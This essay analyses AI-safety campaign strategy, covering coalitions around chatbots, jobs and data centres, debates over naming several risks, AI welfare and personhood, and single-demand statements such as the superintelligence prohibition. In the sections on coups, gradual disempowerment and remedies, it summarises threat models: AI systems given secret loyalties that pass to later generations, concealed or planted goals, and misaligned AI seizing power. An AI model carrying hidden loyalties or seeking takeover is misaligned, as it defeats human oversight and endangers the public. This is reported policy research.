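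The authors concede that their use of psychology is "inferential" and that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate in messages about AI. The message tests are therefore better evidence for their advice than the theory is.

### From a chatbot law to a frontier AI law

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that if campaigners rouse parents to demand action on chatbots, the resulting laws could also protect people from catastrophe. To prevent suicides, a legislature might require companies to test systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept liability for harm and protect whistleblowers. A regulator could later use the same powers on more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single agenda. Others who favour this approach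 point to the UK's Online Safety Act, which followed a teenager's death and has expanded since.

The overlap is partial. An agency that audits chatbots will have inspectors and legal powers that it can use elsewhere. But a test of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not reveal whether a system is concealing its goals, and a rule about products on sale does not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The paper warns that a campaign could stall at age limits or parental controls, which would calm the public without helping anyone to govern AI. To avoid this, campaigners have to keep presenting each harm as evidence that wider rules are needed. Those who start with harms to children must therefore raise frontier AI eventually, and by then their listeners may already have the protections they wanted.

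Jobs may be a weaker starting point for warnings about AI than they seem. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports on focus groups and on experiments in several countries. People in the focus groups cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The experiments tested competing political messages about the economic effects of AI. The messages changed which policies people preferred but made them less likely to take political action.

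### Organised people against industry money

Alex McCoy, head of left coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never have more power than the industry "unless it is allied to constituencies who can lend their power together". Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Scientists who warn about AI have credibility, but they cannot spend as much or deliver many votes. Allies could add other kinds of pressure, since workers can strike, customers can leave, and voters can remove a politician who listens only to donors.

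McCoy would organise people already affected by AI, because he expects them to fight hardest. Surveys by Trippenbach and colleagues give this some support. Poorer respondents worried more about AI, and the researchers suggest that they see it as part of a system that is already failing them. McCoy calls problems with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres "symptoms". He says the underlying problem is that a few billionaire investors and executives are gathering enormous power and answer to nobody.

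This describes power concentration better than it describes misalignment. If a government took over the AI companies and shared the profits, it would satisfy much of the anger at billionaires, but its engineers could still lose control of a superintelligence. McCoy's coalition could win its main demand without reducing the risk of extinction.

His argument allows campaigners to say different things to different audiences. They could warn legislators about extinction, as ControlAI does, and talk about children or electricity bills at a public meeting. Some supporters of this approach would also divide the work, with the public making AI impossible for politicians to ignore and experts writing the rules.

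### What opponents of data centres have won

Local campaigns against data centres show that organised people can stop or delay large projects. In the first three months of 2026 they blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same months. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reported that opponents blocked or delayed another 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

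In the latest figures, a different firm, Relae, counted 16 projects that community pushback had stopped altogether in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren (2026) reported in *Data center cancellations double* that they were worth about $64 billion. Local governments formally rejected seven and used zoning bans to stop four, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae's count leaves out projects that were only delayed, so the fall from 45 to 16 does not mean that the opposition is fading.

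Local opposition did not cause every setback. Exponent (2025) noted that an early Data Center Watch report had listed several large projects that no local group opposed, and that the company had sometimes withdrawn a proposal and then submitted a similar one nearby. Shortages of electrical equipment have also delayed construction. Uko (2026) reports in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* that total investment in data centres was rising in September 2026 despite the opposition.

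The effect on politics is easier to see. State legislators filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026. Politicians from both parties proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting one. New York's governor has since launched a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centres. After the November midterms, when some places voted on data centre ballot measures, several leading House Democrats urged a national moratorium. No warning of extinction has led to legislative activity on this scale.

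But little of this activity concerns what AI systems can do. Most opponents object to data centres' effects on electricity bills, water and land. One resident told local media that the public, not the developer, pays for infrastructure improvements. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that the state and local governments that have paused construction are using the time to write rules on land use, infrastructure, water and electricity. Such rules do not restrict what a company may train in its existing data centres. A developer that pays for its own power supply and uses little water has also addressed most of the objections.

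One federal bill did connect data centres with catastrophic risk. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would ban the construction of data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", redistribute its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. It would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws addressing "AI safety concerns and existential risks", according to a summary quoted in a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*. Anger about data centres therefore gave Sanders a chance to propose rules on catastrophic risk.

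In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026), Shakeel Hashim wrote that the bill doesn't define "safe" or "effective" and has almost no chance of becoming law. Sanders talked about extinction at length when he announced the bill. Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" too, but about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs.

### Leicht's case against a popular movement

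Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks campaigners should not try to build a popular movement at all. His main argument, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), is that most people who want AI regulation have not studied arguments about loss of control, so a movement would have to appeal to their feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies. He wrote that it would also need very simple claims, and he took the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book as an early sign of them.

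Simple claims tend to go with fixed demands, which Leicht thinks are unsuitable for AI because rules have to change as the technology does. He argues that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, its demand would already be unworkable. Experts can drop an outdated proposal, but members of a movement may see dropping it as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could point to road deaths. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling, so it is harder to persuade supporters that a new demand serves the same purpose.

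Leicht expects more popular causes to take over such a movement. Politicians could satisfy a general demand for "AI regulation" with measures that do little about catastrophic risk, and supporters who joined out of dislike for big companies might be content with that.

Leicht also fears that a movement would waste two assets AI safety already has. One is public support that looks spontaneous. In 2025, 99 senators voted to reject a proposed freeze on state AI laws, and he believes popular opposition mattered because nobody could dismiss it as the work of paid organisers. The other is the credibility of experts. Radical activists can make moderates look reasonable by comparison, but only if the public can tell the two apart, which is harder because AI safety groups often share funders.

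Sherman's career illustrates this danger. The Center for AI Safety hired him as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later. Podcast clips had surfaced in which he described burning down the AI labs as the right response to the race between them. He said he regretted the wording. But Sherman was talking about the danger to people's lives, so a campaign only about extinction runs the same risk.

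Leicht does not object to campaigns about near-term harms. He would like separate groups to speak for workers, artists or young people, and he praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material. Like Leicht, Trippenbach and colleagues oppose a popular movement focused narrowly on AI safety, but they want campaigners to tie everyday harms to catastrophic risk, while he would keep frontier safety separate.

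### What an omnicause would trade away

After Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced their bill, Leicht applied his argument to it in *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026). He described an "anti-AI omnicause" of people worried about jobs, wealth, the environment and extinction. Omnicause is a critical term for a movement that takes on so many causes that none stays central. Such an alliance can block a law, as it did with the freeze on state laws, because its members only have to agree on what they dislike. To pass a law, they have to agree on the details, and almost every other group in the alliance has more voters and lobbyists than the people worried about catastrophe. Leicht predicts that the people worried about catastrophe would get a pause on construction but not the export ban, or limits on releasing models but not on using them inside a company.

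He thinks a partial victory would be worse than none. If only the United States paused, the money, chips and researchers would eventually move to other countries, perhaps ones where democratic governments have no influence. An election-year Congress would be tempted to celebrate a domestic moratorium and postpone the treaty it depends on. He also doubts that a proposal from the edges of both parties can win 60 votes in the Senate. Moderate Democrats condemned the bill within hours, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First".

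The bill's export clause weakens this prediction a little, since Sanders included it before he had to bargain. But Leicht knew about the clause and argues that it would be easy to give up in negotiations. His claim that a partial victory would be harmful is plausible for a pause in one country but not for a law requiring outside testing, which would still be useful if the rest of a package failed.

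In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht extended the argument to public attention. He expects that once AI becomes a major political issue, people will blame it for unemployment and cultural grievances whatever their cause, and policy will follow the public mood. The fate of Sanders's proposal, for example, may depend more on what voters think of democratic socialism than of AI. He would therefore keep rules that require precision, including those on frontier safety, away from public attention for as long as possible.

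Leicht admits that this delays the public's say, and that the objection "keeps me up, too". He replies that elected representatives may try to find a solution first and let voters judge them on it afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of ordinary legislation, but it is less convincing if superintelligence could arrive before voters can judge.

### The fear of polarisation

A coalition of unions, environmentalists and opponents of billionaires could also turn AI safety into a cause of the left. One reader of Transformer objected to its call for a broader movement, arguing that a purely left-wing campaign will not move a right-wing administration. Leicht's *AI & Jobs* explains that Republicans in office would find it hard to turn against AI because they are in charge while it transforms the economy and need to hold together an alliance of technology investors and Trump's base.

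So far the issue has not split along party lines. Republicans and Democrats have both proposed state moratoria, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the Sanders bill. Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, and Senator Marsha Blackburn were prominent opponents of the freeze on state laws. But Trump has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", while leading House Democrats want a national moratorium. If the parties keep moving apart, Republicans may reject both the warnings about extinction and the objections to data centres from a campaigner who has tied the two together.

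The reader's answer was to address conservatives in their own terms. He suggested that many of them might be horrified by a future in which people live on state payments and can no longer improve their lives through work. A jobs campaign built on this argument would not sound left-wing.

### McCoy's reply

McCoy told Transformer that views like Leicht's are "anti-politics". He said Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. If people worried about catastrophe stay out of politics, their concerns "will be left out".

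This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to keep AI out of public debate. Leicht himself grants that some AI issues will become prominent whatever campaigners do, and that seeking public attention is rational for them if companies refuse every compromise. Part of the industry does seem to prefer a fight, given how much money Leading the Future has raised.

McCoy has a weaker answer to the prediction that larger partners will trade catastrophic risk away. Campaigners can join a coalition and still lose the clause they joined to win. To keep it, they would need something their allies want, such as money, respected scientists or help with drafting, and be willing to withhold it. Transformer's Hashim thinks that riding the populist wave may be the only way to get extinction considered at all, but that the foundations of a lasting coalition "look shaky". Campaigners also have little experience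 to draw on. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* observes that almost no major AI safety organisation has done any coalition-building, and that until recently PauseAI was the only exception its author knew of.

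## The case for naming every serious risk

Sherman treats jobs and data centres as ways into the subject of extinction. If it were proved that AI could never kill everyone, a campaigner who used them only in this way would no longer have a reason to mention them. People who want to name every serious risk would keep warning about the others, because they think each one matters in itself.

The best known of them is William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He works at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) listed "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress would bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, a race to grab resources in space, and digital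 beings that deserve moral consideration. They argued that people cannot just solve misalignment and leave the rest to future AI systems.

### MacAskill on talking in public

Later that year MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, wrote that the dangers of advanced AI other than misalignment and engineered diseases are together as big as those two "or even bigger". Most of the essay is about what members of the movement should work on, and he suggested that perhaps 15% of them should work mainly on neglected subjects such as power concentration and AI welfare for now. He suggested a larger share for the movement's online public debate, about half of which should be about the transition to advanced AI, because the ideas are fresh and AI already attracts interest. He also expected people to discuss these risks a great deal before many could find jobs working on them.

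MacAskill criticised what he called a "PR mentality", in which people ask what is good for their movement's brand instead of which ideas are true, important and underappreciated. He thought the movement would be controversial whatever it did, so a little more controversy would do it little harm. His argument resembles MIRI's case for candour, but it leads him to name more dangers. In a footnote he added that a truthful speaker can still choose words carefully and anticipate misunderstandings.

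MacAskill was writing for members of his own movement, who may happily spend an evening on an unfamiliar argument. A campaigner with only a minute to speak can follow his advice to say what she believes, but she doesn't have time to go through his list. He also conceded that his case may seem very weak to someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, since preventing it would then matter more than anything else.

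### Coups as a danger of the same size

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. The head of an AI company could order his systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation, which would pass it on until armies were using systems that obeyed him. Or a few officials could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, hack military robots or design new weapons.

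The forum post that announced *AI-enabled coups* called the danger "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". It also suggested that if fear of a takeover does not persuade governments to slow AI development, a warning about coups might, and might achieve many of the same goals. Someone who fears both dangers equally isn't using one as a way to talk about the other, even if the suggestion sounds like one of Sherman's side roads.

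### The argument from accuracy

Soares's rule that campaigners should talk about the danger they actually fear also applies to people who fear several. Suppose a campaigner thinks a coup is about as likely as a takeover by misaligned AI, and about as bad, but tells a minister only about extinction. Everything she says may be true, but the minister will still assume she has mentioned the main dangers. He may then decide that the government should take over AI development and put one trusted person in charge, without knowing that she thinks this would make a coup easier. Similarly, if she believes that AI systems might suffer in enormous numbers but doesn't tell him, he might subsidise the mass production of such systems without knowing about that risk.

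By this standard, Yudkowsky can talk about little except extinction, while Davidson would have to mention coups and MacAskill would have to cover several subjects. A coalition of such people can share a script only if none of them disbelieves any of it.

But a warning can be accurate without listing every risk. A doctor who warns a smoker about lung cancer but forgets heart disease does him little harm, because quitting smoking helps with both. The omission would do much more harm if the treatment for his lungs damaged his heart. Similarly, a campaigner who leaves out a danger misleads people most when her remedy would make that danger worse.

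A list of risks can also mislead. A legislator who hears about five dangers together may think they are equally serious, even if the speaker thinks one is ten times as likely as another. Weak arguments can also make a strong one less persuasive. To be accurate, a speaker with several fears has to say which are the greatest.

Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that talk of extinction gives the public a false picture of AI safety as a field. She and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers in the field and found that very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while about two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to make systems safer. She wants policy to start from failures that people can already measure, and points out that societies can agree that financial models should resist manipulation even if they never agree on the probability of extinction.

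Her review shows what researchers had published by November 2023, but it does not show which dangers are largest. She answered the objection that fixes for today's systems will not work on superintelligence by pointing out that aircraft inspection grew into strict rules over decades as engineers learned from failures. However, engineers were still there to improve the rules after each crash, and nobody would be if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone.

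### From lost jobs to lost control

Some people would name several risks because they think one leads to another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden takeover, as AI replaced them in the economy, culture and government. Krueger, a co-author, nevertheless began with extinction when he spoke to the Canadian committee, so a person can believe in several routes to disaster and still choose to open with one.

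The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. As AI does more work for less money, people lose their wages and their say in business decisions. A government that can tax AI companies and staff its offices with AI has less reason to please its citizens. AI also comes to produce most of what people read and watch. In the past, beliefs that killed people or stopped them from working tended to die out, but such beliefs could spread once the economy no longer needs people. Each loss makes the others harder to resist, since people without money have less political influence. Eventually even leaders hand their decisions to AI, because they fear losing to rivals who already have.

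Davidson, who co-wrote the coups report, doubts the last step. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, he pointed out that when people stop earning wages, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are human. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. He also thought that people with money would keep deciding which culture sells, and that others would copy those who were visibly flourishing, though he admitted that this argument wasn't conclusive.

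He accepted that a state with no need for its citizens might neglect them. But he could not see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned. Truthful AI advisers would warn these leaders of what was coming, and the group would be small enough to reach an agreement. He guessed that everyone losing power even though researchers had solved alignment was ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misalignment.

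If he is right, most of the chain holds except its ending. Job loss could still leave most people powerless, but under a small group of people rather than AI. A campaigner can therefore say with some confidence that mass unemployment could lead to concentrated power, but she has much weaker grounds for telling workers that losing their jobs is a step towards extinction.

Others doubt that people would let any of this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out protest, conflict and changes of mind, so society reaches catastrophe without serious opposition. Davidson thinks people could respond to the problems as they emerged, because by then they would understand them better.

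The coups report gives a reason to doubt this. It warns that strikes and civil disobedience may fail once AI can do the strikers' work, so people may be unable to resist however much they want to. They would have to act while employers and governments still needed them, and they are more likely to do so if someone has told them why it is urgent. So Jedlička's objection to the forecast is quite a good argument for giving the warning.

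### Remedies that pull apart

A campaigner can list several dangers without much trouble if one policy helps with all of them. Many campaigners want to slow AI down, so a danger fits on their list if its natural remedy would slow AI down.

Slowing AI development would usually help with misalignment, since researchers need time to learn how to control more capable systems. But MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2026 that the pauses he had seen proposed would do harm. He argued that lagging companies would catch up with the leaders and everyone could keep stockpiling chips, so progress would be even faster once somebody broke the pause. He would rather slow down later, when AI begins to automate AI research. A person can therefore name many risks without accepting MIRI's remedy, or even its timetable.

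Some remedies for power concentration would also help with misalignment without slowing AI development. MacAskill proposed that governments require each leading company to write down how its AI should behave and give strong evidence that the AI complies and has no hidden goal. The rule would cover goals planted by an insider or a foreign government as well as goals that developed by accident during training. Audits, monitoring and better security against tampering also help with both dangers.

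Centralising AI development is a much harder case. A single, well-guarded government project might seem safer than several companies racing each other, because it could stop to test its systems without falling behind. The coups post ends with a story in which the US government puts all frontier AI development under one director in 2030. He replaces his researchers with AI systems loyal to him and builds the same loyalty into the systems he supplies to the military. Eventually combat robots surround the White House on his orders. To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable systems among several parties and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. But those suppliers would compete with each other, which is one reason companies hurry.

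MIRI's treaty would also gather chips in a few places, but under international supervision and to halt development. The supervisors would have no superintelligence to command, so a coup is less of a worry than in the story. Supporters of the treaty would still have to explain what would stop the supervisors from using the chips themselves. Even a simple pause affects the two dangers differently. MacAskill considers it a drawback that more companies would reach the frontier, but Davidson and colleagues think the danger of a coup is greatest when one project is far ahead, so by their reasoning this may be a benefit.

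Readers of the coups post raised further conflicts. One suggested that leaders who feared a rival's coup might install their own allies in AI companies and speed up the race with China. Another argued that if a human dictator would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and his coup would end the race that makes a takeover likely, then preventing coups might do more harm than good. Someone replied that a person attempting a coup would have to trust AI systems that few others could check, which would make it easy for misaligned systems to seize power. The same person granted that some measures against coups could make an AI takeover more likely, so each has to be judged separately.

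The usual remedies for economic disruption are taxes, payments and retraining, which leave companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. These remedies could make a halt harder, because people living on dividends from AI companies would lose income if development stopped. Rules that keep people in their jobs would slow the use of AI at work, but not the training of more powerful systems.

Measures to protect AI welfare can have opposing effects. A ban on building systems that might suffer would slow AI development, while giving such systems rights could limit how people may control them.

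### AI welfare beside human control

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about AI systems with subjective experience, which covers perceptions and feelings such as pleasure and pain. The table gives the median estimates of the probability that such systems exist.

| | US adults | AI researchers |
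|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 5% | 1% |
| By 2034 | 30% | 25% |
| By 2100 | 60% | 70% |

People are therefore likely to disbelieve a campaigner who says that today's AI systems suffer, but not one who says that future systems might. The median adult surveyed would want to be 67% confident that a system had experiences before giving it at least some moral consideration. AI has changed a great deal since 2024, and public opinion may have too.

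A campaigner seems to contradict herself if she says that people must always be able to switch AI off and then adds that switching it off might wrong it. The survey suggests many listeners would resolve this tension in favour of control. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and only 14% disagreed. Support was lowest for giving such systems autonomy or civil and political rights. People were largely divided over whether to protect the systems' welfare for its own sake.

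The welfare message that such systems should not be built at all fits well with control. Dreksler and colleagues found that 41% of the public agreed that developers should never choose to build them, while 31% disagreed. Among AI researchers, 17% agreed and 59% disagreed.

Coalitions that campaign for human control have taken a firmer line. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which Tegmark helped to coordinate, brought together Steve Bannon, progressives, unions and faith groups in March 2026, according to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). One of the declaration's 34 principles is that no AI system may have legal personhood and that "AI systems should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". The signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, who had earlier called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly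 dangerous".

Under the second half of this principle, an AI system could deserve personhood, and developers should not make one that does. Many people who worry about AI suffering would support that. But the first half would deny personhood to every system, including one that deserves it and was made by accident or by a developer who ignored the second half.

Pope Leo XIV also warned, on 30 October 2026, of the risks of giving AI systems rights or legal personhood. InfoVaticana reported the speech in *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026), under a headline calling machines instruments, not persons. One of the Pope's reasons was that he wanted developers of AI agents to bear clear responsibility for what the agents do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was in the audience, quoted him in *Report from the Vatican* (2026) as saying that people have a duty to "guide,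 change and, when necessary, reject" uses of AI. The Pope would be a strong ally for a campaigner who wants to slow AI, but she may lose his support if she also asks for AI rights.

She could avoid some of this conflict by separating welfare from personhood. Many countries punish cruelty to animals without treating animals as legal persons, and a law could forbid cruelty to AI systems while leaving owners responsible for what their systems do. Respondents to the survey were more willing to give legal protection than political rights to AI systems that have experiences.

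People who consider silence about AI welfare a serious error think far more is at stake than an awkward pitch. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, the moral philosopher MacAskill said that companies are heading towards a society of humans and trillions of AI beings with no idea how the two could live together ethically, and that he had no idea either. If such systems can suffer, companies could run enormous numbers of them before anyone had established that they do, and people would be reluctant to stop once the economy depended on the systems' work. In 2026 MacAskill predicted that concern for AI rights would be mainstream within five years. If he is right, campaigners who had taught the public that AI could never be more than a tool would have to retract that claim.

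MacAskill also thinks that treating AI systems as parties with interests could make people safer, because a misaligned system might accept a deal instead of trying to take over. If that works, AI welfare and human control conflict less than they appear to, but people would need a way to make promises that the system had reason to believe.

These reasons count more against denying that AI could matter morally than against leaving the subject out of a short pitch. A campaigner who talks only about extinction has not claimed that AI systems cannot suffer. But if every campaigner leaves out AI welfare, legislators will hear about it mainly from people who oppose AI rights. A campaigner who thinks AI might come to deserve personhood also cannot honestly sign a declaration that rules it out for every system, even if she agrees with the other 33 principles.

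## One demand supported for many reasons

The coalition behind the Pro-Human AI declaration had to agree on 34 principles, but Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, needs her supporters to agree only that companies should pause training frontier AI. Someone who was highly sceptical about extinction but worried about misinformation, plagiarism and job loss once asked her how she planned to appeal to people with similar views. She replied that PauseAI US was a coalition of people who want a pause "for whatever reason they may have".

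Elmore says PauseAI includes artists angry about copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want to protect their digital likenesses, diplomats concerned about global inequality, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes. She and most of PauseAI's leaders mainly fear extinction, though she also worries about sentient AI. She argues that a pause would help with all of these problems, so members do not have to decide which matters most.

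A pause would help with some of these problems much more than others. If training stopped tomorrow, companies would still have the models that imitate artists and make deepfakes, and employers could keep replacing people with them. A pause would protect artists only from what future models could do. That is a good reason to support it, but a pause would leave most of their current complaints unresolved.

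### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

The Future of Life Institute tried the same approach on a much larger scale on 22 October 2025. Its one-sentence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the development would be done safely and controllably. The statement is 30 words long, only slightly longer than the extinction sentence of 2023.

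The preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* also borrows the Center for AI Safety's aim of creating common knowledge about experts and public figures, but it describes them as people "who oppose a rush to superintelligence", not just people who take the risks seriously.

Extinction was the only danger from AI mentioned in the 2023 sentence. The 2025 sentence does not mention extinction, but its preamble lists it last, as "even potential human extinction", after economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, and risks to national security. A reader who finds extinction far-fetched can still sign out of concern for civil liberties.

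The two conditions for lifting the ban also appeal to different people. Scientific consensus matters most to someone who fears losing control of AI. Requiring public buy-in gives a say to someone who fears for her job, and she could withhold her consent even if scientists had solved the control problem.

### Who signed

The new statement attracted kinds of people who had rarely signed the 2023 one. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), listed the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck alongside Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama. The signatories also included Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed both statements.

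The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 sentence, but none of them was among the signatories that the Future of Life Institute announced for this statement. The institute did list researchers from their companies and from Meta, and a few executives of other AI companies. The 2023 sentence did not require the laboratory heads to do anything, while the new demand, if met, would stop them from building what they say they want to build. Without their signatures, a campaigner cannot tell a legislator that the heads of the companies making the technology support her demand. Their absence also makes it harder for critics to dismiss the statement as industry hype.

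Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of October. A later count, on the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters, is 134,015, nearly five times as many as had signed the pause letter by May 2023. Comparing this with the number who signed the 2023 sentence would mean little, because the public could not sign that one.

A milder demand can bring back people who work at AI laboratories. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools the world would need to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not say that anyone should use it yet.

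The Center for AI Safety has also moved towards the one-demand approach. It is collecting signatures for Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by YouTube creators. The campaign lists scams, deepfakes, competition for artists, surveillance, pandemics and human extinction, and makes the single demand to "slow down AI".

### Different ideas of superintelligence

Hardin quoted signatories of the October statement who gave very different reasons for supporting it. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that grooms children, turns people into "slop junkies" and makes money from advertisements. He wrote that this was what big technology companies meant by superintelligence. Russell described the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that might cause extinction, and said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Johnnie Moore, one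 of the evangelical leaders, called superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary.

Gordon-Levitt, Russell and Moore would probably disagree about what a bill should require. Strict rules on chatbots and advertising would deal with much of what Gordon-Levitt described, but a company could obey them and still lose control of a superintelligence. If scientists proved that they could control one, that would remove Russell's main objection, but Moore might still oppose building it.

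Some of the creators in Team Human have a similar problem. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation. Slower development would not remove fake videos made with existing models.

### Do recruits come to care about extinction?

A campaigner who mainly fears extinction might not mind these differences if people who join for other reasons later come to share her fear. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's director, Joseph Miller (2026), hopes that they will. He thinks job automation and autonomous weapons are important in their own right and also "a good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction, because people find them easier to imagine. His group presents the risks as a single spectrum along which society moves as AI becomes more powerful.

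An organiser at PauseAI Global, the international body, used to believe something similar but abandoned the view after about a year of "soul-searching". The organiser had reasoned that people who go vegan for the environment usually come to accept the moral arguments too, so people who supported a pause for any reason would eventually come to worry about extinction. Appealing to other concerns seemed a more efficient way to recruit people because more of them would listen at first.

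In practice, the organiser found it hard to recruit them at all. PauseAI approached Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, and persuaded its organisers to share PauseAI's material. "We literally got zero uptake from that," the organiser wrote. A few media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organiser was still not sure why, but concluded that these efforts had brought PauseAI no victories or momentum, and that any momentum would have taken it in the wrong direction.

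The organiser then adopted a rule that everything PauseAI does should put the threat of extinction "front-and-centre". PauseAI can still protest about something in the news if it connects the subject to extinction. For example, when it protested against Google DeepMind for breaking safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, it used placards, speeches and a comic sketch to present extinction as a main reason to care about the broken promises.

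The organiser expected artists to join and then change their minds, but hardly any joined, so this account shows very little about whether recruits convert. It is also one person's recollection of one Facebook group and a few press campaigns. Many members of a large group may never see a given post, and those who did see it may have wanted a lawsuit against AI companies more than a pause. The organiser did not try an extinction message on the same group for comparison.

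Other branches have recruited such people. Elmore says her coalition includes them, though she gives no numbers. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. His group therefore keeps its message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and returns to it when someone raises data centres. If half of the members still care mainly about something else, joining cannot quickly or automatically make extinction people's main concern, but some of the other half may have arrived with different worries and changed their minds.

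The analogy with veganism is also weaker than it looks. Someone who has given up meat for the climate has already made the sacrifice the moral argument requires, so she can accept that argument without giving up anything more. An artist who signs a petition about copyright has not changed her life in a way that makes extinction easier to believe in. To find out whether artists who join come to worry about extinction, PauseAI could ask new members what worries them most, ask again a year later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who never joined, since news about AI may change people's minds anyway.

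Not all recruits become interested in AI risk through the expected issues. The biomedicine graduate to whom the organiser was replying advised campaigners to start with jobs, deepfakes and totalitarianism and raise extinction later, but he had become interested in AI risk himself because of the 2023 extinction warning.

### The London march

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK tried out a coalition by marching through King's Cross in London with other organisations. These included Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms of current AI products, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Pull the Plug's founders were Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

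The partners made different demands. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause, as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already done in principle. It saw this as a first step towards binding international regulation. Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legally binding powers to decide how companies develop AI.

They also invited people separately. PauseAI's sign-up page promised a march of groups with different concerns that would "make all our voices louder". The other page, *March Against The Machines*, said AI had begun to reshape how people work, write, think and talk to each other. Miller had kept the two brands apart so that PauseAI's message would stay focused on the risks of future AI.

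Attendance peaked at about 300, according to Transformer, and Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion in a church afterwards. The Spectator Australia's *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march* (2026) reported 100 people at the opening rally. The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* (2026) mentioned "hundreds" of protesters. Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), written by a volunteer, described "thousands", but no independent report supports that number.

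Even 300 was far more than the few dozen who had come to a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The coalition may have helped, but AI had also improved a lot in those eight months, and Miller expects AI progress to be the main cause of his group's growth.

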